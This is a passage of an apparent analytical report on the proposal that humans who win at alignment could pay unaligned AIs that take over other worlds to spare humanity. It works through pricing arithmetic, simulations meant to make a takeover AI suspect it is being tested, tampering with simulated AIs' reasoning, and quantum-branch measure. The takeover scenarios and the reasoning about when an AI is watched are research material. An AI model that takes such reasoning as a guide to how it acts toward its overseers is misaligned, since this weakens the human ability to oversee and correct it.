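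If 200 states split the reachable universe equally, any one of them could cover Matolcsi's ceiling with one part in 500,000 of its share (own arithmetic). One government's agreement would then be enough, unless other governments had to approve how each state used its territory. Citizens who wanted to pay would have to persuade their own government. *How to Make the Future Better*, part of a series by the philosopher William MacAskill, warns that this could become much harder, because even democratic countries could turn autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies.

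How much say citizens keep also depends on what the state gives them. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* finds that people have more control under a sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of the public, or universal basic capital, where they own assets themselves, than under universal basic income, where they only receive money. Personal assets work best for this payment because a willing minority can spend its own. Spending from a public fund needs the approval of whoever runs it, or of a majority of voters if it is democratic. People on a basic income could pay only if they could save enough to buy galaxies.

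Epoch AI also mentions ownership rules that let minority shareholders veto certain changes in company policy. Such a veto would help opponents of the payment more than supporters, because supporters need to get the payment approved and a veto can only block changes.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a system that could make the payment either very easy or impossible. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI that enforced a short universal code: respect property, don't destroy the universe, and don't create astronomical suffering. These nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for public goods, including resources for impartial moral purposes. A tax of 0.000001% would cover Matolcsi's ceiling (own arithmetic), and no one would have to volunteer.

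But Forethought also wants legitimate authorities to be able to update the code. Its example is a new prohibition that everyone votes for. Supporters of the payment could block a ban that needed a unanimous vote, but if a simple majority were enough, people who disliked giving galaxies to paperclip maximisers could ban it everywhere, even for those using their own property. Forethought leaves open how people would decide on prohibitions, so its proposal doesn't settle whether opponents could ban the payment.

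### One settlement for everyone

People might also never divide the universe. An aligned AI could instead work out a single plan from everyone's preferences and carry it out everywhere. Writers on alignment often discuss one version, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the AI acts on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Matolcsi reads Soares's comments as implying that everyone would converge on one such set of values.

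If everyone converged on total utilitarianism, nobody would pay. Matolcsi answers that a future without even a tiny faction of dissenters, or one where dissenters may not act on their values, doesn't sound very glorious. He hopes for a future with diversity of thought and individual action, and he thinks it very unlikely that no one there would pay. This is a fair reason to want such a future, but it doesn't establish how likely one is.

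A single plan doesn't have to leave minorities out, though. Suppose the AI adds up everyone's preferences with equal weight, and the payment uses one part in 100 million of the universe. If almost everyone has linear values, each of them loses a hundred-millionth of what the universe is worth to them. The plan includes the payment if

fraction of people who want it × its value to them ÷ the value to them of the whole universe > 1 in 100 million

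If 80 people valued saving the losing world as much as everything in their own universe, the two sides would be exactly equal. The equal-share model also gives 80. If one person in a thousand wanted the payment made, each would need to value saving the losing world at only a hundred-thousandth of the universe (own arithmetic).

Whether the AI makes the payment depends on how it combines people's preferences. An AI that adds them up would make the payment even if only a small minority wanted it. One that follows the majority might not, and one that requires unanimity would let a single objector block it. The people who choose the method would have most of the power, and they would probably choose it before anyone knew how people would vote.

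*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) considers the possibility that even if most people never adopt the right values, those who do might still get most of what they want by trading and compromising with the rest. Supporters of the payment would be in a good position to bargain, because they want only a few hundred galaxies and could give up their say over almost everything else in return.

### Newcomers and digital minds

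The equal-share model counts only the people alive at the time of the division. If later generations or digital minds also received equal shares, each share would be smaller. With a thousand digital minds for every person now alive, it would take 80,000 whole shares to cover Matolcsi's ceiling. That is still one owner in 100 million, so the payment would be no harder to raise if the new owners were as willing to contribute as everyone else.

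Digital minds created after the danger had passed might not be willing to contribute, since they would have no friends or relatives who could have died in a takeover. If none of them contributed, the 80,000 shares would all have to come from the original 8 billion people, or one person in every 100,000. Once newcomers outnumbered the original population by more than about 100 million to one, even all of the original population's shares would not cover the price (own arithmetic).

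If the universe were divided only once, and children and copies had to share what their makers owned, people couldn't gain a larger share by multiplying. A commenter on *Contra AI 2040* pointed out that if there were later rounds of distribution, people could claim more by cloning themselves or raising offspring who shared their values. The reply was that a person and their clones could count as one owner. Without such a rule, both supporters and opponents of the payment could copy themselves.

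AIs might also become owners themselves. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, argues that the best returns would go to AIs that someone had instructed, directly or indirectly, to seek them. If the law let AIs own capital, they would end up controlling all of it. A winning world with that law might not stay one for long, so its people would have to make the payment, or set the galaxies aside for it, while they still owned enough.

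## How the chance of alignment success changes the price

The estimate that 80 people could offer the AI a large enough reward for sparing humanity assumes a 50% chance that alignment succeeds. If the chance is lower, the AI is less likely to be rewarded, so the reward has to be larger and more people have to contribute.

Suppose alignment succeeds in ten of a hundred equally likely worlds. In each of the other ninety, an AI takes over and decides whether to spare the people there. If all ninety AIs spare them, they give up ninety times the sparing cost in total. The ten worlds where alignment succeeded have to make that up, so each pays nine times the sparing cost. If alignment succeeds in only one of the hundred worlds, that world has to pay ninety-nine times the sparing cost.

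### The AI's condition

The general rule depends on the sparing cost, *c*, and three other quantities. The *success chance*, *p*, is the probability that alignment succeeds. The *payment*, *x*, is the fraction of the reachable universe that people in a winning world spend on the AI's goals. The *keeping chance*, *q*, is the probability that they actually pay.

An AI with linear values compares two policies before it knows which world it is in. If its policy is to kill everyone, it gets the whole reachable universe with probability 1 − *p* and nothing otherwise. If its policy is to spare them, it gets slightly less, 1 − *c*, with probability 1 − *p*, but it also gets *x* with probability *p* × *q*. Sparing people is at least as good for the AI when the average gain covers the average loss:

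p × q × x ≥ (1 − p) × c

Dividing both sides by *p* × *q* gives the smallest payment the AI would accept. At exactly that price it has no reason to prefer either policy, so people would want to offer more. The *margin*, *m*, is the multiple of the break-even price that they offer:

x = m × c × (1 − p) ÷ (p × q)

Soares gave nearly the same condition in the comments on Matolcsi's post. He agreed that if humanity survives in one part in X of reality and offers one part in Y of its universe, the offer is worth something to the AI as long as 1/(X × Y) is more than the AI would lose by preserving the humans. His condition leaves out the factor 1 − *p*, which hardly matters when success is unlikely. He doubted, however, that the humans' offer would be the best one the AI received.

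The condition can be met only if the AI still gives weight to worlds where alignment succeeded. An AI that is sure it has won and cares only about the world it can see in effect sets *p* to zero, so no payment is large enough. The formula also assumes that both sides agree on a single value of *p*, although writers dispute what kind of probability it should be.

### How many people it takes

The *coalition* is the group of people in a winning world who pool their shares to make the payment. Its size is 80 × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* whole shares. This assumes that there are 8 billion equal shares, that the sparing cost is at Matolcsi's ceiling of one part in 100 million, and that the AI gets no margin and is certain that people will pay.

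| Success chance | Payment per unit the AI gives up | Whole shares, break-even and certain to pay | Whole shares, tenfold margin and 50% chance of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 9 | 178 |
| 50% | 1 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 9 | 720 | 14,400 |
| 1% | 99 | 7,920 | 158,400 |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 80,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 million | 80 million | 1.6 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | about 100 million | almost all 8 billion | more than exist |

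(Own arithmetic.)

Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, proposed a similar ratio in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He thought 10% a reasonable estimate of the chance of success, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that people should give the AI ten planets of paperclips for each planet with humans on it. At 10%, the AI breaks even at nine planets, so ten is slightly more than it needs. The range of his estimate matters far more than this rounding. At 1%, the AI would need 99 planets to break even, and at 100%, alignment is certain, so there would be no unaligned AI to trade with.

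Even if alignment has a 0.1% chance of success, a coalition of only one person in 100,000 is enough to break even, or one in 1,000 if each member gives 1%.

### The margin and the chance of payment

Turchin also guessed at the keeping chance. He reasoned that a young AI would not know whether people who had won would follow through, so it would put the probability at 0.5. That doubles the price compared with certain payment. The price is inversely proportional to the keeping chance, so at 5% it would be twenty times the price under certain payment.

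Nobody has worked out what the margin should be. Matolcsi wants the payments to exceed what the AI gives up "by a wide margin", and he expects people to raise one part in 10 million, which would be ten times his ceiling. Greenblatt guessed that a total payment of about that size would probably get decent results. In another comment, he described a deal in which the AI gives up less than one part in 100 million of its universe and expects to gain one part in a million elsewhere. He said he chose this margin, which is at least a hundredfold, to avoid an argument about whether the payment was big enough, and he thought people could probably pay much less.

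With a tenfold margin, a 50% chance that the promise is kept and a 10% chance of alignment success, the coalition is 80 × 9 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 14,400 people, or about one person in 556,000 (own arithmetic).

A margin also helps if people and the AI estimate the chance of alignment success differently. Suppose people believe it was 10% and the AI believes it was 1%. At the break-even price, people would offer nine units for each unit that sparing them costs the AI, but the AI would want 99. With a tenfold margin they would offer 90, which would satisfy any AI that puts the chance above about 1.1%. The same margin could instead cover a sparing cost ten times higher than people thought, but it couldn't cover both mistakes. A tenfold margin is also far too small if leaving people alive adds a one-in-a-million risk to the AI's rule, as Habryka's objection suggests it might. The coalition of 14,400 would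 then have to grow to 1.44 million (own arithmetic).

### What the payment costs people on average

Someone deciding today whether to support the trade doesn't know whether they will ever have to pay. They have to pay only if alignment succeeds, so their average cost is the payment multiplied by the success chance:

p × x = m × c × (1 − p) ÷ q

The average number of shares humanity gives up across all worlds rises far more slowly than the payment from each winning world as success becomes less likely. With no margin and certain payment, the average is 40 shares at even odds, 72 at a 10% chance of success, and a little over 79 at 1%. It never exceeds 80, however small *p* becomes (own arithmetic). Each winning world pays more when there are fewer of them, but the average is limited because the trade always hands over 80 shares for each losing world it saves.

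Dividing by *q* makes people who are certain to keep their word pay more. If the AI gives them only a 50% chance of paying, they have to offer twice as much, and since they do pay, they pay twice as much on average.

Whether the trade is worthwhile for people doesn't depend on *p* at all, as long as each extra galaxy they give up matters to them as much as the last. Suppose they value saving the people in a losing world at a fraction *V* of what their own universe is worth to them. They gain (1 − *p*) × *V* on average and lose *p* × *x*. Substituting the price for *x* cancels the success chance from both sides, and the trade is worthwhile when

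V ≥ m × c ÷ q

With a tenfold margin and a 0.5 chance that the promise is kept, a person should support the deal if saving a world where alignment failed is worth at least one part in 5 million of their own universe (own arithmetic). Someone who would agree at even odds of alignment success has no reason to refuse when the chance is 1%. They would have to give up 99 times as much after a success, but they would be far more likely to need the AI to spare them.

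### When the payers run out

A low success chance can still make the trade impossible, because a winning world can't spend more than it has. At a success chance of exactly one in 100 million, the break-even price would be all but 80 of the shares. At any noticeably lower chance, the whole reachable universe wouldn't cover the price. With a tenfold margin and a 0.5 chance that the deal is kept, the lowest workable success chance is about one in 5 million.

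The trade would fail well before that if only some people contributed. The next table gives the lowest chance of alignment success at which various groups could still cover the price.

| Who contributes | Break-even and certain to pay | Tenfold margin and 50% chance of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives everything | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5 million |
| Everyone gives 1% | 1 in a million | 1 in 50,000 |
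| One person in a thousand gives 10% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| One person in a thousand gives 1% | 0.1% | 2% |
| One person in a million gives everything | 1% | 17% |
| One person in a million gives 1% | 50% | 95% |

(Own arithmetic, with Matolcsi's ceiling for the sparing cost.)

Matolcsi writes that only astronomically low probabilities of success would defeat his argument. That is true if humanity as a whole pays, but not if only a small group of enthusiasts does. If one person in a million gave 1%, they could only just cover the break-even price at even odds of success. If sparing people delayed the AI by only a month, the price would be about 600 times lower at Ord's rate, and the same group could cover it even if the chance of success were as low as about 0.17% (own arithmetic).

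Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, reached the same limit from the AI's side. He compared the trade to Alice and Bob negotiating over a chocolate pie when both know that Alice would probably win a fight for it. Bob can expect only a small piece, roughly in proportion to his chance of winning. By the same reasoning, humanity could get something like a fraction *p* of the universe from an AI, and would need to give up roughly *c* ÷ *p* to secure its survival. He added that a fraction *p* might preserve humanity for one year but not for a billion.

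That last worry seems misplaced if delay is the AI's main loss, because the AI loses that time at the start. If people can offer enough to be spared for the first year, they can probably offer enough for the rest. Greenblatt replied to Bushnaq that one part in 100 million of the AI's expected resources should be enough to keep it from killing everyone.

Habryka, who also accepted the basic argument, described such trades as a multiplier on people's success in aligning AI. The winners give up part of what they control, so anyone who wants the trade to work still has reason to make alignment more likely. An extra percentage point makes the most difference when the odds are poor. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% cuts the break-even coalition from 7,920 people to 3,920, whereas raising it from 50% to 51% cuts it only from 80 to 77 (own arithmetic).

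### Why more simulations don't lower the price

Matolcsi's original plan has the winners run many simulations, and more if they discover that alignment was unlikely to succeed. A large number of simulations might seem able to replace a large payment. If the winners run a million, nearly every AI that seems to have taken over Earth is inside one, so an AI should be almost sure that it is being tested.

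For an AI that maximises expected value, only the total payment across simulations matters. Matolcsi agrees that paying ten planets in each of a million simulations is equivalent to paying 10 million planets in a single one. If the chance of alignment success is 10% and sparing humanity costs 200 galaxies, his upper limit, the break-even payment is 1,800 galaxies in total. Split among a million simulations, that is about 180 million stars each, far less than the 200 galaxies the AI would lose if its world were real. But the AI would put the probability that its world is real at only about nine in a million, so 180 million stars per simulation is just enough to offset the expected loss (own arithmetic).

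He would still run many simulations, because an AI that isn't a perfect calculator might care more about whether it is probably in a simulation than about the exact expected payment. He expects that splitting the payment among many simulations would add little to the total, because running them would use few resources compared with the payment. If the chance of alignment success is 10%, it takes more than nine simulations in each winning world to make an AI think it is more likely than not in one. At 0.1%, it takes more than 999 (own arithmetic).

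Bushnaq objected that an AI that had taken over could also run simulations of young AIs. It could let them pursue their goals without punishment, which would reassure its younger self that killing people was safe. It would also need fewer simulations than humans would, because it is more likely to win. If humans had a 0.1% chance of winning and humans who won ran a million simulations, the AI could run 100,000 and make it about 99% likely that a simulated AI was in one of the AI's simulations (own arithmetic). Matolcsi answered that running simulations is the easy part. The AI would also have to outbid humans for the simulated AI's cooperation, and with linear values it has no reason to give up more than one planet's worth of resources to get one planet.

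Bushnaq doubted that this contest would happen. He thought a sensible paperclip maximiser would choose the policy that produced the most paperclips across all the worlds, given its chance of winning and how much people would give it. The formula uses those quantities and has no term for the number of simulations.

Another commenter suggested that the winners could run fewer simulations by asking their aligned AI how likely success had been. If success had been likely, an unaligned AI that found itself in charge would already suspect it was in a simulation, since it would be odd for such capable people to have failed. The winners would then need to run simulations only if they had won by luck. Even if this worked, an AI with linear values would still want its expected payment.

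### Diminishing returns

So far, both sides have valued every galaxy equally. If people don't, their average cost no longer levels off as the chance of alignment success falls.

Suppose 8,000 people form a coalition and pay the break-even price. Each gives 1% of their share if the chance of success is 50%, 9% if it is 10%, and 99% if it is 1%. If every doubling of resources is worth the same amount to them, as is roughly true of money for many people today, giving up 1% or 9% is about as bad as it would be with linear values. Giving up 99% is nearly five times as bad, because each galaxy matters more to a person the fewer they have left. With 80,000 members and the same 1% chance, each would give 9.9%, and the loss would be only about 5% worse than with linear values (own arithmetic). With diminishing returns, a lower chance of success is therefore a reason to recruit more people instead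 of asking the same people for more.

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, doubts that people will keep these values. He says money has diminishing returns today partly because people spend it on means to other ends and use up the best opportunities first. Future utilitarians would spend resources directly on what they ultimately value, where he doesn't expect the same effect. Losing a hundred-millionth of their resources would matter much more to them than it seems to now.

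The AI's values affect the price much more. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes the principle of mutual insurance: if two parties are risk-averse about their own wealth, and their risks don't coincide exactly, they can both be better off in expectation by sharing the risk. Its example is an agreement between the United States and China to share resources when each has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. Humans and an unaligned AI would suit this kind of deal if both were risk-averse, since one side wins exactly when the other loses. But a paperclip maximiser is not risk-averse about paperclips, so it gains nothing from being insured. It only sells insurance to humans, and wants full compensation for what it gives up.

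An AI with diminishing returns would sell for far less. Suppose that it values the resources it has in each world by their square root, so that four times as much is worth only twice as much. Giving up a small fraction *c* of the universe in a losing world then loses it only half as large a fraction of the value. In a winning world, where it would otherwise have nothing, even a small gift is worth a lot. If it is certain that people will pay, its condition becomes

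p × √x ≥ (1 − p) × c ÷ 2

If alignment had a 10% chance of success, the AI would accept about 4 million stars, whereas an AI with linear values would want 1,800 galaxies. If the chance were one in a million, the coalition would be 200,000 people instead of 80 million.

Diminishing returns make the AI much easier to pay at moderate odds, but they don't make the trade work if success was almost impossible. When the chance of success is low, each tenfold fall in it makes the price a hundred times higher. The limit therefore hardly moves: the whole universe stops being enough at about one in 200 million, instead of one in 100 million without diminishing returns (own arithmetic).

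### Simulating poorer and less competent worlds

Matolcsi also suggests that humans who solve alignment could simulate societies less coordinated and less prepared than their own. An AI that took over a badly run world and believed humans there had very little chance would then have to consider that it might be in a simulation run by a more capable version of humanity, for whom alignment was much easier.

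They could also simulate an Earth in a much smaller universe. An AI there would have less to give up, so a small part of the real universe would be a huge reward. An AI in our world could likewise suspect that the simulators lived in a universe far larger than ours. If theirs were a thousand times larger, they could give the same number of galaxies by giving up a thousandth as large a fraction of their universe. At a success chance of 0.1%, the price would fall from about 80,000 of our shares to the equivalent of 80 of theirs (own arithmetic).

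His third idea is to interfere with the simulated AI's reasoning so that it underestimates humanity's chances. A real AI that arrived at a very low estimate could not then be sure its calculation was sound. Matolcsi is unsure whether it would be ethical to tamper with a simulated mind like this, and thinks the other two ideas would achieve a lot without it.

Greenblatt objected that the first two ideas matter only if the AI follows causal decision theory or is otherwise bad at decision theory. An AI that reasons well would base its decision on how much each kind of world contains and what people there would give it, rather than on the number of simulated copies.

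A simple example supports him. Suppose half of all societies are competent, with a 20% chance of success, and half are clumsy, with a 0.1% chance. If each kind pays only for its own losing worlds, the break-even coalition is 320 people in a competent world and about 80,000 in a clumsy one. If all the winners pay for all the losers, it is 716 people in either kind of world (own arithmetic). The clumsy societies are much better off, but only because the competent ones pay more than twice as much. Simulating clumsy societies can't create the extra resources, so somebody in a competent world has to agree to provide them.

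Matolcsi replied that this was the deal he had in mind. People today don't know how competent their civilisation is, so they could decide now to help less competent civilisations if they succeed, in the hope that more competent ones make the same decision. Greenblatt accepted that this might work as insurance, as long as the argument didn't depend on surrounding the AI with simulated copies of itself.

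He was less persuaded about smaller universes. He expects that a sound way of comparing worlds will give each one a weight, and that people will have to pay more to save a world with more weight. Matolcsi admitted he found this version confusing, especially if there might be infinitely many levels of larger universes. If the number of levels is finite, the people in the largest universe will eventually learn that nobody above them is making the same choice, and will then have no reason except charity to help anyone below.

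### When doubt makes both sides offer less

In the formula, people respond to the AI's doubts by offering more. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has described a case where each side instead offers less because it isn't sure the other exists. He calls the result a "double decrease".

His example has two agents who can never meet but can each help the other. Helping is easy at first and gets harder. An agent that has already given an amount *y* loses *y* per unit by giving slightly more. If both are certain that the other exists, each gives 1 unit. Each loses half a unit in total and receives 1, so both end up half a unit better off.

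If each thinks there is only a probability *r* that the other exists, each stops after giving *r* units, at a cost of *r*²/2. It receives *r* units in return, but only with probability *r*, so its average gain after costs is also *r*²/2. At a probability of 50%, the gain from trading falls to a quarter of what it was, and at 10% it falls to a hundredth, because the partner is less likely to exist and gives less if it does. Armstrong finds that the same thing can happen in larger groups, particularly if one action can benefit several members at once.

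Armstrong's agents already know that they exist, and he deliberately leaves out bargains made before anyone knows who they will be. Matolcsi's trade relies on such a bargain, at least in the version without simulations. Survival is also harder to divide than the help in Armstrong's example. An AI can't usefully leave Earth half habitable, so it would refuse any offer below a certain size.

Armstrong's argument does apply if the AI has several ways of sparing people, such as the uploads that Greenblatt thinks might take only a trillionth of its resources. At a success chance of 0.1%, with payment certain and no margin added, eight whole shares would pay for the uploads, while paying Matolcsi's ceiling price to leave people free on Earth would take about 80,000 (own arithmetic). If the AI doubted that people would pay, it might well choose the uploads.

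## Whether any surviving world could pay for a lost one

Someone who gives alignment a 20% chance of success might mean that a fifth of all worlds like ours succeed, or that almost all of them share one outcome, which has a 20% chance of being success. The price formula gives 320 whole shares at break-even in both cases. But in the second case, if the shared outcome is failure, hardly anyone is left to pay.

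Soares made this objection in 2022, when a commenter suggested trading with nearby *branches* where alignment succeeds. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history splits whenever a quantum event has more than one possible outcome, and each outcome happens in its own branch. The *measure* of a branch is its weight relative to the others, and it works like a probability.

Soares answered that believing in a 20% chance of success is different from believing that 20% of branches succeed. You might think there is more than a one-in-a-billion chance that something can break the light speed limit, but you wouldn't conclude that one photon in every billion breaks it. Success may likewise depend on facts nobody knows yet: how hard the technical problem is, how open the public is to argument and how sensibly governments respond. These may already have settled the outcome in nearly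 every branch that starts from today.

### A universe for one star

Soares made a rough calculation to illustrate the problem. Suppose alignment would have succeeded only if 75 quantum events, each with even odds, had all gone the right way. The branches where alignment succeeded would then have a combined measure of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one part in 4 × 10²². The reachable universe holds between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so even if the survivors offered their entire universe, an AI with linear values in a branch where alignment failed would value the offer at about one star.

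He picked 75 because that is roughly the point at which a whole universe buys only one star. He wasn't estimating that humanity is 75 events away from success, and he later wrote that the number didn't come from any attempt to work out the odds. Still, he doesn't think it is too pessimistic. He guesses that if people die, the branches in which those same people live have a measure far below 2⁻⁷⁵.

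One star is worth far more to an AI than Earth's matter or sunlight, but at Ord's rate a star would make up for a delay of less than a thousandth of a second (own calculation).

### Easy worlds and hard worlds

Suppose people think alignment is equally likely to be easy, in which case 99.9% of branches succeed, or hard, in which case 0.1% do. Their overall chance of success is 50%. Assume that the cost of sparing humanity is at Matolcsi's ceiling, that there is no margin and that payment is certain. An AI that used the 50% figure would then ask for 80 people's shares, while one that had learned alignment was hard would ask for about 80,000.

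The AI wouldn't need to understand why alignment failed in order to demand a higher price. If alignment were easy, only one branch in a thousand would contain a takeover, so an AI that has taken over should already be 99.9% sure that alignment was hard.

The two possibilities are more extreme in the last column of the table. If alignment is hard, only a fraction 2⁻⁷⁵ of branches succeed, and if it is easy, all but that fraction do.

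| What the AI takes into account | Shares it asks for if 0.1% of hard branches succeed | Shares it asks for if 2⁻⁷⁵ of them succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original 50% belief | 80 | 80 |
| That it has taken over | about 40,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| That alignment was hard | about 80,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ |

(Own arithmetic.)

The reachable universe has only 8 billion shares, so 3 × 10²⁴ shares would equal about 400 trillion reachable universes. Yet an AI that kept to the original belief would still ask for 80.

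The AI can ask for so little because it counts on receiving shares in worlds where alignment is easy. If alignment is hard, those worlds don't exist. In the milder example, 999 AIs would each give up the equivalent of 80 shares, and people in a single winning world would give 80 in return. An AI that knew this and still spared people would be acting like Nesov's player, who pays Omega even though the coin fell the same way in practically every parallel history.

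Beliefs about alignment are rarely this extreme, which helps the trade more than one might expect. Suppose people give a 10% chance that the outcome is truly open, meaning that half of branches succeed, and split the other 90% equally between the extreme cases in the last column. An AI that knew only that it had taken over would then ask for about 1,500 shares. If people gave the open case one chance in a thousand, the AI would ask for about 160,000, or one person in 50,000 (own arithmetic). Nearly all of its expected payment would come from the open case.

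If the AI later established that alignment had been hopeless, it would no longer accept either price, unless it was updateless about that as well. This is a second reason for Matolcsi's rule that the AI should commit itself before it becomes much better informed, because a young AI may not yet know whether humans ever had a chance.

### Where the branches part

Matolcsi doubts that the measure of success is anywhere near as low as 2⁻⁷⁵. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he also asks why the calculation should start from the present rather than 200 years ago. He thinks the trade only needs civilisations similar enough to ours that his writing the proposal is evidence that they would come up with one like it.

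Soares replied that moving the starting point creates a different problem. The people in branches that split from ours recently are the same people as us and would have strong reason to care about us, but nearly all of those branches have failed too. Branches that split off long ago survive more often, but they have far more lost worlds to help besides ours. If the range is extended to all evolved life, some of it might care enough to help any other species.

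He is unsure when the outcome became or will become fixed. It might be weeks, months or years before the end, but he doesn't think it is decades, because over decades chance events change who is born. He thinks 75 well-chosen quantum events 50 years ago could very likely have saved us, but that the same number very likely couldn't if they happened only once people could hear an AI's self-replicating factories approaching. For events starting in 2024, his best guess was that saving us would take more than 75, though he hadn't thought about it in detail.

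Matolcsi answered that an earlier starting point includes more surviving worlds as well as more lost ones, and only the ratio matters. That is correct about the price. Suppose one in a billion of the branches that split off five years ago survive, and one in ten of those that split off 50 years ago. Survivors who paid only for the five-year group would each need about 80 billion shares, ten times as many as exist. Survivors who paid for the 50-year group would each need 720 (own arithmetic, with invented survival rates).

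They would, however, be paying mostly to save strangers, since hardly anyone under 50 would exist in both worlds. Soares adds that people can be very strict about who counts as the same person. A friend of his once tossed a quantum coin for a treat, lost, and was sad that somebody else, in another branch, would get to eat it.

Greenblatt thinks people would be more generous than this. Many people over 50 would exist on both sides of the split, and they would care about the other versions of themselves and their children. He guesses that the split would reduce how much people value the lost worlds by at most a factor of ten. That seems a small obstacle, because even with a tenfold margin and a 50% chance of payment, people need to value a lost world at only one part in 5 million of their own. Most people who would support paying at all would still be well above that after a tenfold reduction.

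Soares also considered help from much more distantly related civilisations. He imagined that one branch in a billion is as competent as dath ilan, a fictional civilisation much better at coordinating than ours, and that the rest are like Earth and die. Each survivor could use about 30 quantum coin tosses to choose one dead civilisation at random and spend a millionth of its universe on it. Lost worlds would then receive an average of one part in 10¹⁵ of a universe each, which at Ord's rate covers a delay of under three minutes (own arithmetic). He doubted that even this much would arrive, because survivors would struggle to tell which lost civilisations had really existed, a difficulty that is part of the problem of paying an AI whose goals are unknown.

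### What one person's work implies

Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought Soares's career was evidence against such a low measure. Soares works on AI safety, presumably because he thinks his work might change the outcome. Matolcsi pointed out that quantum events influenced whether Soares's parents had him or a different child. If all the quantum events of the last 50 years could change the chance of success by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, Soares's whole life could change it by no more than that, and he would do more good by buying mosquito nets.

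Greenblatt estimated this by assuming that Soares was 35 and that the risk of an AI takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if Soares had never existed. A little quantum randomness 35 years ago decided whether Soares would exist, so a little randomness can change the risk by at least that much. The measure of success among branches that split off 35 years ago should therefore be at least around one in 10 billion, which is far above 2⁻⁷⁵.

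He made the same argument about worlds that split ten years ago. Randomness could have changed the weather or kept Soares from falling ill, giving him one more week of work. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so the effect is about one in 10 trillion.

These figures rule out 2⁻⁷⁵, but they don't make the trade affordable. Greenblatt himself called one surviving branch in 10 billion "rough from a trade perspective". Matolcsi told Soares that one in a billion would be a reasonable estimate, and that at those odds safety work would still be worth doing but a year's delay would be hard to pay for.

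| Measure of success | Sparing cost of 1 in 100 million | Sparing cost of 1 in 5 billion | Sparing cost of 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 10 universes | 20% of one universe | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 100 universes | 2 universes | 1% |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 100,000 universes | 2,000 universes | 10 universes |

(Break-even payment from each winning world, own arithmetic.)

If the odds of alignment are one in 10 billion, Matolcsi's ceiling for the sparing cost is 100 times more than a surviving world could pay. If the cost is one part in a trillion, the bottom of Christiano's range, the payment would be 1% of the universe, or 80 million whole shares. People could make that payment only if a large part of humanity contributed.

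Greenblatt's figures are lower limits because they count only one person's effect on the outcome. Many other people and events could also change it. Matolcsi's examples were a nuclear attack on Taiwan that halts chip development, and a president of El Salvador who legalises experiments on designer babies that turn out to work. He thought the world too chaotic for the combined probability of all such events to be less than 2⁻⁷⁵ over five years.

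Soares agreed that chance events matter more the earlier they happen, and that in some worlds he finds plausible, the measure of successful futures from today is well above 2⁻⁷⁵. Those are the worlds where his choices make a difference, so he has reason to act as if he is in one. But he saw no conflict between working on a problem and thinking that its outcome is already fixed. He asked whether you would give up on a fully deterministic universe because its fate was fixed, if you lived in it and didn't know whether it would survive.

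Soares's reply exposes a gap in the argument from his career. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the outcome is close, and that in close worlds his work improves the odds by one in 10 million. On average, his work then improves the odds by one in 10 billion (own arithmetic), as Greenblatt assumed. In the other 999 cases it may make no difference, and the measure of success in the doomed ones could be arbitrarily low. Greenblatt admitted that his argument was messy because he had averaged over some facts that would make Soares very helpful and others that would make him useless.

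Given this argument, Soares can't be confident that success always has a tiny measure, but a doomed world may still have few surviving neighbours.

### Insurance with other civilisations

If nearby branches fail together, help might come from further away. A commenter on Soares's 2022 post suggested a "mutual insurance pact of evolved minds", in which species that manage to align their AIs help those that don't. Greenblatt developed this idea in his exchange with Soares, arguing that more competent aliens might bail us out even if species similar to humans always fail.

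His first, cautious guesses were that evolved life ends up with 1% of everything and uses a millionth of that to save others from being killed. That is one part in 100 million overall, which would be just about enough to meet Matolcsi's ceiling.

This could be charity, but Greenblatt thinks it could also be the kind of insurance Matolcsi had in mind, arranged between civilisations that don't yet know how competent they are. Each would agree to spend a thousandth of its resources on rescuing the others if it succeeded. Only those that would have kept the agreement would qualify for rescue. If one in a thousand succeeded, each lost world would get an average of one part in a million, a hundred times Matolcsi's ceiling (own arithmetic).

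Soares restated the scheme with smaller payments, assuming that one civilisation in a thousand survives and that each survivor gives a millionth of its resources. He then divided by another thousand to account for distance, transaction costs and the cost of outbidding competing offers. That leaves one part in a trillion for each lost world, which covers only the lowest estimates of the cost of sparing humanity.

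He also objected that competent civilisations would have no reason to join. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker who already has a grapefruit-sized tumour in his throat, where the smoking is humanity's incompetence and the tumour is death by AI. People wouldn't share a cancer insurance pool with him, though they might give him money as charity.

Greenblatt replied that the smoker could have joined at age ten. He imagined planets that each put their risk of takeover at 50%, but could find out with more thought that it was almost 0% or almost 100%. Before doing that thinking, every planet would prefer to make the deal, though those that found their risk was almost 0% would then want to leave.

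Soares thought a competent civilisation would be suspicious of an offer that holds only for those who don't think too hard about it. It makes sense to ignore a distant digit of pi if someone pays you enough, but much less sense to ignore whether you are good at reasoning, because you need that to judge the offer. He expected competent civilisations to find better insurance elsewhere. For example, a civilisation that feared a small group of its own rogues might launch an AI too early could work out what that AI would want and pay it directly.

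Greenblatt didn't think the pool needed members clearly more competent than us. Soares seemed to put humanity's own chance of success at around 15%, so as far as we can tell now, we might be among the civilisations that pay. Even in the worst tenth of cases, Greenblatt expected more than 0.1% of civilisations that look about as competent as ours to keep control. At 0.1%, each survivor would pay one part in 100,000 of its universe. On his own more hopeful view, about 30% would keep control in those bad cases, and the price would be 187 whole shares. Both prices are this report's own calculations.

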